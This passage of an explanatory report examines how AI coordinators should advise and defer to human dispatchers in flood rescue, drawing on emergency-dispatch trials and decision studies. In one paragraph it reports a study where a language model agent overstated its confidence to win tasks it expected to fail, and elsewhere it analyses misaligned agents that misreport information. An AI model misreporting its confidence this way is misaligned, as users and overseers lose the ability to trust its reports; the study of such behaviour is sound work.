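where H is the share of real themes that people accepted, F is the share of false ones they accepted, and Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A lower c means that people say yes more readily. It fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with an explanation added. People who saw only the evidence kept about the same standard as those with no AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the bare recommendation. Knowing more about the task improved people's ability to tell real themes from false ones but didn't protect them from the shift.

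In this experiment, the screen layout changed how readily people said yes. In a rescue service, that should depend on how serious the organisation considers a wrong yes compared with a wrong no.

The study most like an operations room gives some support to showing recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases and a countdown clock. The clinicians had to decide whether each injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When AI gave them a summary of the facts and a recommendation, their odds of deciding correctly were 80% higher than with no AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions, but it was also not significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation. Neither kind of help slowed decisions.

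The recommendations themselves may not have produced the gain. They appeared only at the end of each case, and clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct recommendation in 15 of 306 decisions. The answers clinicians had settled on before the recommendation appeared were already more accurate in this group (64%) than without AI (56%). Chance or differences between the cases may therefore explain part of the result.

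Unlike the choice between X and Y, all these tasks had a correct answer. The experiments can therefore guide how the program presents estimates, such as crew 1's chance of reaching A, where a recommendation with checkable reasons may well help. A recommendation on whether to help the most people or the worse-off household would only add the program's own weighting, and a coordinator who accepted it might not notice that they had made a value judgement. That is a reason to show options for this choice, though none of these studies tested doing so.

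Any reasons in the message should come directly from the calculation. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 Americans, more than half of whom considered truthful explanations essential or very desirable in an AI that helps to allocate kidneys. They also cite evidence that language models' written reasoning often differs from the process that produced the answer. A model that writes a justification for X after the optimiser has chosen it may give persuasive reasons that played no part in the choice.

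### Order, wording and defaults

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers had deliberately trained one AI to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

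Without AI, participants showed no significant bias. When the biased AI told clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so were 54% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. When the same AI only flagged calls for "risk of violence", those differences disappeared. But the milder wording also weakened good advice. A suggestion from the unbiased AI multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.7 when worded as an instruction, but by only 1.6 when worded as a flag.

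Descriptive wording isn't neutral either, as *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, argues. A message giving only the expected rescues would favour X, and one giving only the lower of the two chances would favour Y. The sample message includes both and describes each household's loss in the same units.

The program also has to list one plan first, and that may influence the coordinator's choice. The radiologists may have stuck with the first diagnosis on the list partly because it came first, though the list was ranked by likelihood, so its position was also evidence for it. Random order would stop the program from consistently favouring one kind of plan, but a tired coordinator may misread a layout that keeps changing. Ordering the plans by crew number keeps the layout fixed and avoids consistently favouring one kind of plan, as long as crew 1 isn't always the stronger crew.

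If a language model helps to draw up the options, its choices can depend on presentation too. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favoured options near the start of long lists. With 160 options, having the model compare them in several different orders raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested models on allocating health care. The models chose an option labelled "decide randomly" in 79% of trials, and in 59% when the same option was labelled "decline to choose". The program should therefore use fixed names for plans rather than let a model invent them for each message.

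The default may influence the choice most, since a busy coordinator can select it by doing nothing. In the sample message, the default is X. Some plan has to go ahead eventually, because keeping both boats at the slipway delays help to both households. Before the flood, the organisation should choose the rule for setting the default, and the message should state the default plainly.

### Coordinators under pressure

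One objection to showing trade-offs is that coordinators don't have time to compare plans during a flood. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* reports that the psychologist Gary Klein and his team found that firefighters made 78% of their decisions in under a minute. Experts rarely compared options side by side. They considered one course of action and moved to another only if they rejected the first.

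Options can also arrive too late. In the trauma experiment, clinicians had finished with a third of the decisions before the recommendation appeared. More elaborate methods take even longer, and the water could reach the stairs while the coordinator uses them. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared two investment assistants in a study of 21 people. Participants spent about nine minutes on the task when the AI only recommended trades, and 17 when they first had to write down their own reasoning for the AI to comment on.

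But time pressure also makes it riskier to show a single recommendation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, the average weight people gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had to hurry. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, cites research suggesting that people follow AI advice less blindly if they have enough time to decide after receiving it.

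A good display may reduce the time that comparison takes. Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013) describes a method that shows emergency managers their options as a picture, so that they don't have to simulate each one mentally. In *Operationalizing C2 Agility*, the method's developers write that such displays improved speed, accuracy and confidence in their earlier experiments. This is older work by people with a stake in the method, and it doesn't show that a coordinator could handle one such comparison after another.

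It is better to make most of the value judgements beforehand. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, distinguish a choice from the strategy for making it, such as a rule, and note that people often choose the strategy in advance to make the choice easier. Wang warns that handing every hard choice back to a person would defeat the purpose of automating fast decisions.

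For the boats, the organisation might agree to maximise expected rescues unless that plan leaves a household with less than a 0.25 chance and another plan would raise it above that minimum. Under this rule, X goes ahead without a message because B has a 0.3 chance. If the minimum is 0.4 instead, X falls below it and Y doesn't, so the program asks the coordinator. It should interrupt only if the difference is large enough to matter and the coordinator still has time to answer.

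The organisation can run the rule on data from a past flood to see how often it would have interrupted someone. If it would have done so thirty times an hour, the organisation has left too many priorities undecided, and its staff will have to settle more of them before the next flood.

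## When to act and when to wait for approval

Even after settling its priorities, an organisation has to decide which assignments the AI coordinator may send by itself and which need a person's approval first. Deferral means that the system passes a decision to a human instead of making it. This gives someone a chance to catch a mistake, but the household needing help waits longer.

### A rule for deferring

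Suppose the AI coordinator gets 10% of its assignments wrong, and review by the human coordinator cuts this to 4%. Each wrong assignment lowers someone's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. Before counting delay, review raises the average chance of survival by 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 points per assignment. If each minute of delay lowers that chance by 1 point, a one-minute review raises it by 0.8 points overall, and a two-minute review lowers it by 0.2.

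In general, let e be the error rate without review and e′ the rate with it. If L is the harm from one error, d the harm from each minute of delay and t the wait in minutes, the system should defer when

(e − e′)L > dt

The left side is the expected harm that review avoids, and the right side is the harm of the delay. In the example, the two are equal at 1.8 minutes.

The rate e′ has to include mistakes the reviewer introduces, such as replacing a good assignment with a bad one. If the reviewer approves everything, e′ equals e and waiting is never worthwhile.

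Both rates should come from checked assignments of the same type, because a system's stated confidence can mislead even when its underlying estimates are good. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a game in which an AI agent reports its confidence and a user decides whether to hand over the task. The agent earns a fee for every task it gets, whether or not it succeeds. Honest reporting can't last, because if the user believed every report, she would put failures down to bad luck and the agent could exaggerate without losing her trust. The researchers then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chances of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. A developer who rewards an AI coordinator in training for closing cases without human help creates a similar incentive.

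### When nobody answers

The rule also depends on somebody answering. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that managed meetings for members of the authors' research group. At first, an assistant that had passed a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then made the assistants decide for themselves if the user hadn't answered within five minutes. One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time had run out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

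The researchers replaced the fixed limit with a calculation of each strategy's expected value:

EU = ∫ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of the decision, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until then. The system can use these to compare strategies, such as asking the coordinator and waiting for an answer however long it takes, or asking and then deciding by itself if no answer comes within two minutes.

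One of their results is that a system that was right to ask should never stop waiting for an answer if the chance of getting one each minute stays constant and the harm from waiting grows steadily. Suppose the human coordinator takes a minute to answer on average. Waiting then gains 1.8 points a minute and loses 1, both at the start and after ten minutes.

In a flood, though, silence is evidence that something is wrong. If there is a 10% chance from the start that the coordinator's connection is down, that chance rises to about 45% after two minutes without an answer. Waiting longer would then do slightly more harm than good, so the system should stop waiting. If the water is rising faster and faster, the system should stop waiting sooner.

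The system can also gain time for a review, as the meeting assistants did by postponing a meeting. An AI coordinator could send a crew to the slipway to start the engine while the human coordinator reads the proposal. If getting ready takes three minutes and the review takes two, the review adds no delay. Scerri and colleagues found that gaining time helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very high nor very low, since otherwise the answer will either come quickly anyway or not come at all. Emergency services do the same without software. Hudspeth and Taylor (2026) reported in *‘We were ready to go’* that leaders in Kerr County, Texas, credited early warnings and crews staged in advance after a deadly flood that July.

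### How a surge defeats universal approval

Suppose the coordinator has to approve every assignment. A review takes two minutes on average, so the coordinator can clear 0.5 cases a minute, and 0.4 arrive. That looks manageable, because the coordinator is busy only 80% of the time. But cases arrive in clusters and some reviews run long. In the simplest queueing model, where both vary at random, the average time from a case's arrival to its approval is

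1 / (0.5 − 0.4) = 10 minutes

Of those ten minutes, the review takes two and the queue takes eight. At 1 point a minute, each case loses 10 points to the delay and gains 1.8 from the review.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review starts:

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

Here ρ is the share of the time the reviewer is busy, m is the average length of a review, and c² measures how much that length varies. In the simple model, c² = 1 and the wait is eight minutes. If every review took exactly two minutes, the wait would be four minutes. If a few very long reviews raised c² to 3 while the average stayed at two minutes, the wait would be 16 minutes. Once cases arrive as fast as the reviewer can clear them, the wait grows without limit. If one case arrived every minute, the backlog would grow by 30 cases an hour.

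Real floods can produce surges like this. KPRC's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025) describes one in an earlier disaster in the same Texas county. The communications team took seven phone calls between 1:14 and 3:30 a.m. In the next 51 minutes, the two people on duty took 50 calls and handled 114 radio transmissions.

At 4:22, a firefighter asked for a mass alert telling residents to find higher ground or stay at home, and the dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it, according to radio recordings reviewed by CBS News. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that a sergeant approved the request a minute later, but the alert didn't go out for another 40 minutes. Software that sent the alert as soon as the sergeant approved it might have saved those 40 minutes, whereas removing the approval step would have saved only the minute before it.

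Overload can also lead people to review less carefully. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer checks an output only if its estimated risk of error is above a threshold. This threshold rises as the queue grows, because each check delays everyone else. In one of their numerical examples, making risky outputs more common raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%. An assignment with a 25% chance of being wrong would be checked at the lower threshold but go through unread at the higher one. The reviewer in this model is acting rationally, but real reviewers also get tired, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests can make review reflexive.

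*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, proposes limiting what enters review to what the reviewers can handle. This works only if some cases gain more from review than others. Suppose review cuts the error rate by 20 percentage points in a quarter of assignments, but by only 1.3 points in the rest. The average is still about 6. If only that quarter goes to the coordinator, 0.1 cases arrive a minute, and the average time for waiting and review falls to 1 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 2.5 minutes. Each review then loses 2.5 points to delay and gains 20.

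### The AtomicOrchid trials

AtomicOrchid, the location-based game that Wu and colleagues also used, gives some idea of what happens when software directs people on the ground. In the trials Ramchurn and colleagues describe, eight players per session ran around a university campus with phones, carrying virtual targets to safety before a simulated radioactive cloud reached them. Each target needed two players with particular roles, such as a medic and a firefighter. Only headquarters could see the whole cloud.

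In one half-hour session, a human commander directed the players by text message. In two others, with different players, a planning agent sent assignments directly to the players' phones, and they could tap to accept or reject each one. The commander was on the loop, able to watch and send messages. Every session had 16 targets.

| | No planning agent | With agent, first session | With agent, second session |
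|---|---|---|---|
| Targets rescued | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Players' average health at the end (0–100) | 40 | 91 | 72 |
| Lowest health | 0 | 64 | 41 |

A health of zero meant that the player had "died" of radiation.

The players ignored many of the human commander's orders. Without the agent, the commander sent 43 assignments, of which the players discussed only 15. Two led to a rescue, and the players organised the other six rescues themselves. With the agent, they explicitly accepted 24 assignments over the two sessions and completed 15 of them, plus six they had never formally accepted. They refused 11, and in nine of those the agent's next proposal let them stay in their existing team. Part of the improvement may therefore come from replacing a busy chat channel with a short instruction and two buttons, which a human commander could also use.

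While the agent handled assignments, the commanders used most of their messages to steer players around the cloud. They could also correct some of the agent's mistakes. In one case, the agent calculated that the cloud would cover a target before anyone could get there, but it underestimated how fast the players could run. The commander sent them anyway, and they rescued the target.

However, interventions like this often failed. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues) reports that players carried out only five of the 16 task instructions commanders sent in the sessions with the agent. Players were also reluctant to change plans once they had started. *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams* (Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, 2014) reports that players followed 21 of 23 instructions that kept a pair together after a task, but only half of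 the ten that split a pair up. Fischer and colleagues report that compliance fell to 22% when a new instruction interrupted a task.

Only one session ran without the agent, so a weaker group of players or a less able commander could explain the whole difference. The 24 players were mostly students, the commanders were members of the research team, and nobody was in real danger. Ramchurn and colleagues deliberately ran only a few sessions to observe how people dealt with the agent, and did not try to produce statistically significant results.

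### Approval before or after the message

Fischer and colleagues then ran two sessions with headquarters in the loop, approving the agent's assignments before the players received them.

| | On the loop | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 23 of 32 | 28 of 40 |

Approval seems to have filtered out many assignments that players would have refused or abandoned, but the share of targets rescued was about 70% with or without it. Approval can't be credited with all of the improvement in acceptance and completion, because the researchers also redesigned the screens so that players could see their task on a map, and gave headquarters an extra person with a display for editing assignments. The difference in completion rates was statistically significant, but the test treated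 every assignment as independent, even though the assignments in each version came from only two groups of players.

Episodes from the in-the-loop sessions show what a reviewer can add. In one, the agent tried to send a pair of players to a new target because they hadn't both pressed "accept" for the old one. The reviewer at headquarters saw on the map that they were already on their way and told the agent to keep that assignment. In another, the reviewer called the agent's plan "stupid" and swapped three of its four targets for ones close to the cloud. Two players "died", and only one of the three new assignments succeeded. At other times, headquarters approved plans quickly and without discussion, which broke up teams unnecessarily.

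### How much authority to give the system

Letting the AI act without approval is most attractive at the height of a flood, when requests arrive faster than anyone can check them and the person responsible for approval may also be answering the phone. Approving by reflex adds delay without removing errors, and it leaves the human coordinator answerable for decisions they never examined. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own, so even a conscientious reviewer may add little. If the software handles routine assignments, the human coordinator has time for things the software can't detect, as the AtomicOrchid commanders did.

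The best reason to insist on approval is that software can make the same mistake many times. If the map still shows a bridge that the river has washed away, every assignment that crosses it is wrong, and a faster system sends more people there. A reviewer who knows about the bridge can correct all these assignments at once. The deferral rule leaves out this benefit because it covers only the case under review. If 20 more crews were about to take the same route, catching the error once could prevent 21 failures. This is a reason to keep checking a sample of assignments even when each check isn't worthwhile for that assignment alone.

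Formal approval doesn't guarantee control, though. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, argues that a system can acquire real authority by choosing the options and how to frame them, even if managers still sign off. A human coordinator who sees only two plans can't choose a third that the program left out. They need their own map, radio contact with the crews, and a way to ask for a different plan.

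Measuring how many errors a reviewer would catch under pressure requires trials with real dispatchers. We can't determine the number from either argument or from people's willingness to delegate, since people can trust a poor system or distrust a good one.

### Delegating to an imperfectly aligned agent

An AI coordinator may be better than a person at estimating travel times but give too little weight to the crew's safety. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when it is rational to delegate to such an agent. Their answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the kinds of problem it can take on.

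One of their examples shows how a difference in values can outweigh better information. A box contains a payoff of −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice can open it or leave it shut. Opening it gives her 2 on average. Bob has learned one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, leaving the choice to him would give her an average of 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to value every payoff 4 too high or 3 too low, and with those distortions Alice gets an average of only 1.92, less than if she opened the box herself.

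Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision to an agent only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with their own. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less alignment. Suppose that in 100 assignments the human coordinator picks the wrong crew 15 times and the AI coordinator does so five times, and that each wrong choice loses 30 points. The AI coordinator also takes too much risk with the crew in another five assignments. Delegating saves 300 points on the choice of crew, so it is worthwhile if each overly risky assignment loses less than 60 points. That may well be true for sandbagging on dry ground, but the loss could be far higher on fast water, where a whole crew could drown.

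An AI coordinator can message 400 volunteers in a few seconds. This helps if the message is right, but a wrong message puts many people at risk.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a harder case, in which nobody knows whether the AI is aligned. Suppose 40% of patients would benefit from a risky treatment. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who would benefit, −1 for treating one who wouldn't, and 0 for not treating. The AI learns something about the patients that splits them into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how many in each group would benefit. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, the AI reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4. At worst, the groups are the same, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group would benefit and two-thirds of the larger group would. This matches the known total, since two-thirds of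 60% is 40%. The doctors then treat the entire larger group, none of whom benefit, and the average payoff is −0.6.

An AI coordinator could launch the right number of boats each day and still send them to the wrong households, and checking totals wouldn't reveal the error. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the share of cases that the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI's information singles out only 1% of all patients, a misaligned AI can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. Raising the share increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. The worst case assumes an AI that knows the truth and is trying to do harm, so it is a limit on the damage and not a forecast. An organisation could apply the same limit by letting a new system act alone on one type of task in one district, and extending its authority only after checking individual assignments.

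### What the flood changes

Urgency is the usual argument for letting the system act without approval, and it is a good argument for cardiac arrest alerts like PulsePoint's. But urgency can also make errors more harmful, because there may be no time for a second trip. If rising water doubles both the harm of a minute's delay and the harm of a wrong assignment, the longest review worth doing is still 1.8 minutes.

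Being able to undo a mistake changes the calculation more. If someone can correct a wrong assignment so that it loses 5 points instead of 30, review saves only 0.3 points and isn't worth a wait of more than 18 seconds. Sending a crew to the wrong slipway may be this easy to correct. Launching a boat is harder to undo, and gets harder to undo the further the boat travels. Volunteers also have to follow the recall message. AtomicOrchid players rarely followed instructions that interrupted a task, so a cancel button on the coordinator's screen doesn't make an assignment reversible.

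The deferral rule can't be used to choose between plans X and Y, because there is no error rate to reduce. The AI coordinator should ask, unless the organisation has already agreed on a rule that covers the choice.

Requiring human approval may not make dangerous work safer for volunteers. In AtomicOrchid, players stayed healthier when the agent planned, and two "died" after a person changed its plan. But the agent had sensor readings of the cloud, and on a real river there may be no measurement of the current. The software's risk limit, the human coordinator and the crew should therefore each be able to stop a trip, and none of them should be able to force one. The software can warn the crew without waiting for approval.

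When lost communications prevent an AI coordinator from getting approval, it should try to reach a named deputy by another route, such as radio if the internet is down. Its own information may also be out of date, because the same failure can cut off crew positions and river gauge readings. If it can't reach the deputy, it should follow a default that the crews already know, so that it and the crews don't act on different assumptions while out of contact.

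An AI coordinator has more reason to ask for approval in unfamiliar situations, because its past error rates no longer apply. If a dam fails upstream, nobody knows whether the coordinator is wrong 10% of the time or 60%. People may also judge badly, but they can ring someone who knows the valley. The organisation can decide in advance what should trigger a request for approval, such as a river level higher than any in the test data or three crews in a row refusing the same route.

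### Four levels of authority

The organisation can give the AI coordinator a different level of authority for each type of decision.

| Level | What the AI coordinator does | Flood example | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Goes ahead and records the action | Merges two reports about household A, or asks a crew for its position | No answer is needed |
| Act and notify | Goes ahead and tells the human coordinator at once | Sends a crew to wait at the slipway, or warns a crew of a stronger current | The action stands |
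| Propose | Sends the human coordinator one or more plans with a deadline | Proposes crews for A and B on routes that someone has assessed and found to be within the risk limit | The default plan stated in the message goes ahead, if the crews accept |
| Stop and ask | Sends nobody until a person decides | Asks about a trip across a current that nobody has assessed | Nobody launches, the crew stays ready, and the system keeps trying the coordinator and the deputy |

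If considerations point to different levels of approval, the AI coordinator should apply the strictest. A trip to household A may be extremely urgent, but if nobody has assessed the current, the coordinator has to stop and ask. While it waits, it can get the crew ready and ring the household to find out whether anyone can move to a higher floor.

The deadline for answering a proposal should depend on how much harm a delay would do, because a fixed limit of five minutes would be too long for some decisions and shorter than necessary for others. A deputy should receive the proposal early enough to answer before the deadline.

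A surge in requests threatens this scheme less than it would threaten one requiring approval for every request, because the number of boats limits the number of dangerous trips. Two boats that each launch every 20 minutes produce 0.1 launches a minute. If a coordinator reviews only those launches, each decision takes 2.5 minutes on average, including time in the queue, and the crews can refuel while they wait. Hundreds of requests to fill sandbags or knock on doors in dry streets can go ahead without individual approval, while someone checks a sample. If the queue still grows, the organisation needs another reviewer. The software should never move a decision out of "stop and ask" because the reviewers are busy.

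The default for "stop and ask" is the hardest to choose. If nobody answers, the people in household A may drown while a willing crew waits at the slipway. An organisation whose crew leaders are trained to judge moving water could reasonably let them decide if no answer comes within a set time. One that relies on less experienced volunteers should keep the boat ashore.

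## Trials of machine advice to human dispatchers

When an AI coordinator proposes a plan for a person to approve, the organisation assumes that the person decides better with the advice than without it. Two randomised trials have tested machine advice in working dispatch centres, one in Sweden and one in Denmark. Both involved ambulances and paid staff, and used older kinds of machine learning, not language models.

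### MADLAD: choosing who gets the first ambulance

The Swedish trial, MADLAD, most closely resembles the case of two households waiting for one boat. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied moments when an ambulance came free while two or more patients were waiting. All the patients were adults, and a nurse had already decided that they needed an ambulance but not lights and sirens. The trial ran in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024, and a second region, Västmanland, joined for the last six months.

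The researchers had trained a program on past calls. It used the patient's age and sex, the nurse's recorded answers and the words in the nurse's notes to estimate the chances of outcomes such as an abnormal first examination, an emergency drive to hospital, and admission or death. It combined the estimates into one risk score.

When an ambulance came free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. A server then randomized whether the result was shown. If it was, the screen marked the patient with the highest score, in red when the model's confidence was high and in orange when it was low. Otherwise the server only stored the scores. Either way, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before deciding who got the ambulance.

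The researchers judged the decisions using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal pulse, breathing, temperature and other vital signs. They calculated it mostly from the ambulance crew's first measurements. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or if the patients had the same score.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
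|---|---|---|
| Situations analysed | 585 | 660 |
| First ambulance went to the sickest patient by NEWS | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| First ambulance went to the patient with the highest risk score | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

The odds of a correct decision were 28% higher when dispatchers saw the score (95% confidence interval 0% to 63%, p = 0.047). Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, and the score nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over that rate. The score seems to have changed about 27 of every 100 choices, but added only six correct decisions. The other changes either made no difference to the result or cancelled out.

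The finding is fragile. The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They also estimated some missing vital signs, and they acknowledge that repeating this step with different random numbers can change whether the main result is statistically significant. Some dispatchers may have rerun comparisons to see the score. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because no ambulance had left before the next attempt, and 200 of these had begun in the group with hidden scores.

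The trial's monitoring committee found no patient safety problems. That is reassuring for patients whom a nurse has already classed as low priority, but the trial did not include anyone with an obvious emergency and was not designed to test whether the score saved lives.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to someone other than the marked patient in 19% of cases. Spangler and colleagues estimated afterwards that following the score every time would have raised the share of correct decisions from 68.3% to 72.2%. This implies that when dispatchers disagreed with the score, the score was correct about 20 percentage points more often than they were. Under the deferral rule, a review that adds errors is not worth any delay.

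This doesn't justify removing the dispatchers, though. NEWS leaves out pain, for example, so a nurse may have had a good reason to send help to someone with normal vital signs. The researchers had also weighted the parts of the risk score to make it behave like NEWS, while the dispatchers were trying to judge who needed an ambulance most.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the Danish trial, which tested software that analysed emergency calls as they happened. Every second, the software recalculated the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or recorded the alert without showing it.

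The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests between September 2018 and December 2019. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Recognition took 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers began CPR instructions in 65% of calls with alerts and 62% without, also not a significant difference.

Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software was better than the dispatchers at finding cardiac arrests, but it raised many more false alarms.

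| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly identified as not arrests | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

Only 0.7% of the calls were about cardiac arrests, so a false alarm rate of 2.6% on the other calls produced more false alarms than correct ones.

In the group with alerts, dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite the warning on their screens. If dispatchers had seen and followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. A service might well accept that when it has ambulances to spare, but less readily when other emergencies are waiting.

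The trial was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The main analysis included only arrests that the software had detected, and these were probably easier for people to recognise too. The result is weak evidence that alerts can't help, but good evidence that an accurate model can leave dispatchers' decisions almost unchanged.

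### How few studies test real decisions

These two trials are the only randomised ones in a September 2026 review by Lee, Kim and Chang. The review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since January 2021. The other 16 analysed past data or used simulated calls and scenarios. Eleven of the 18 were about recognising or classifying a patient's condition, and only five were about dispatch decisions, such as which request to put first or which route an ambulance should take. None of those five dealt with assigning volunteers.

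None of the eleven studies that developed a new model tested it on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether its probabilities were calibrated. Lee and colleagues rated MADLAD at high risk of bias and had "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial. Their review excluded conference papers and preprints, so it probably missed some recent computer science research. But a broader review, *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (Miles, Brady and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. Of 236 publications on AI in emergency care outside hospitals, 32 were about dispatch, and fewer than 5% of the 236 described sustained use with an evaluation.

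Results on past data can look better than they are. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2023) used data from more than 360,000 emergency calls in Singapore. The model over-triaged 31.1% of the test calls, compared with 45.7% for call-centre staff, and under-triaged 8.1%, compared with 6.7% for staff. The researchers describe the under-triage rates as similar, but in 1,000 calls the model would over-triage 146 fewer patients and under-triage 14 more. It is therefore an improvement only if under-triage is less than about ten times as bad as over-triage. The study also doesn't establish what staff would do with the model's advice.

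### Why advice fails

The Copenhagen dispatchers knew how well the software had performed in earlier tests but rarely acted adequately on its alerts, according to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), which two of the trial's researchers helped write. The paper suggests that the dispatchers didn't trust the system because it raised so many false alarms and gave neither reasons nor a confidence level for its alerts.

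Showing dispatchers how confident the score is may not solve this. In MADLAD, the score's choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but dispatchers followed it about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Timing may matter more. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the comparison when they had an ambulance to send, while the Danish alerts appeared in the middle of a phone call.

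*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study of an automatic system for assigning ambulances, found that dispatchers used it less as events became more complex, when they might need it most. Using it less may be sensible if the software handles complex events badly. If it handles them well, requiring human approval blocks good advice along with bad, and the human coordinator works alone on the hardest cases.

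The opposite failure is automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. The MADLAD figures imply that dispatchers followed at least 13 of the score's roughly 28 mistakes in every 100 situations. They chose someone else in 19 situations, but the score had been right in at least four of those, so they rejected at most 15 mistakes. Some of the mistakes they followed may have been impossible to spot from the call, so the trial can't establish how much of this was automation bias.

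An experiment with airline pilots isolates the effect better, though it was small and did not involve dispatch. In one scenario in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), an AI recommended diverting to Hanover, a poor choice because of the traffic there. Six of the eight pilots who saw the recommendation chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI.

The specialist dispatch staff in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) thought human oversight would be meaningful only if the person had been able to review the information from the call. For a dangerous launch, the AI coordinator should therefore show the human coordinator the messages from households A and B before it shows a plan.

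Advice can also come too late to matter. The Copenhagen software raised its alert after an average of 83 seconds, only 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest themselves. The protocol then told them to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, which used up some of that lead. A quarter of all calls got no advice because the servers were too small for the load and kept going down.

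Many dispatchers can't wait for better advice either. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Norwegian dispatchers described cutting calls short because of their workload and a requirement to answer 90% of calls within ten seconds. In Oslo, when dispatchers failed to identify a stroke, their median assessment lasted 55 seconds. Software that needs 83 seconds would give its advice too late in most of those calls. Some of the recommendations in Mastrianni and colleagues' trauma experiment also came too late. If a boat has already left when the warning appears, the human coordinator can no longer withhold approval and has to try to call the crew back.

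Correct and timely advice adds nothing if the dispatcher would have made the same choice without it. That was true of about nine in ten alerts for real cardiac arrests in Copenhagen, judging by how often dispatchers who could not see the alerts recognized the arrest themselves. The software used only the words of the call, which the dispatcher was also hearing.

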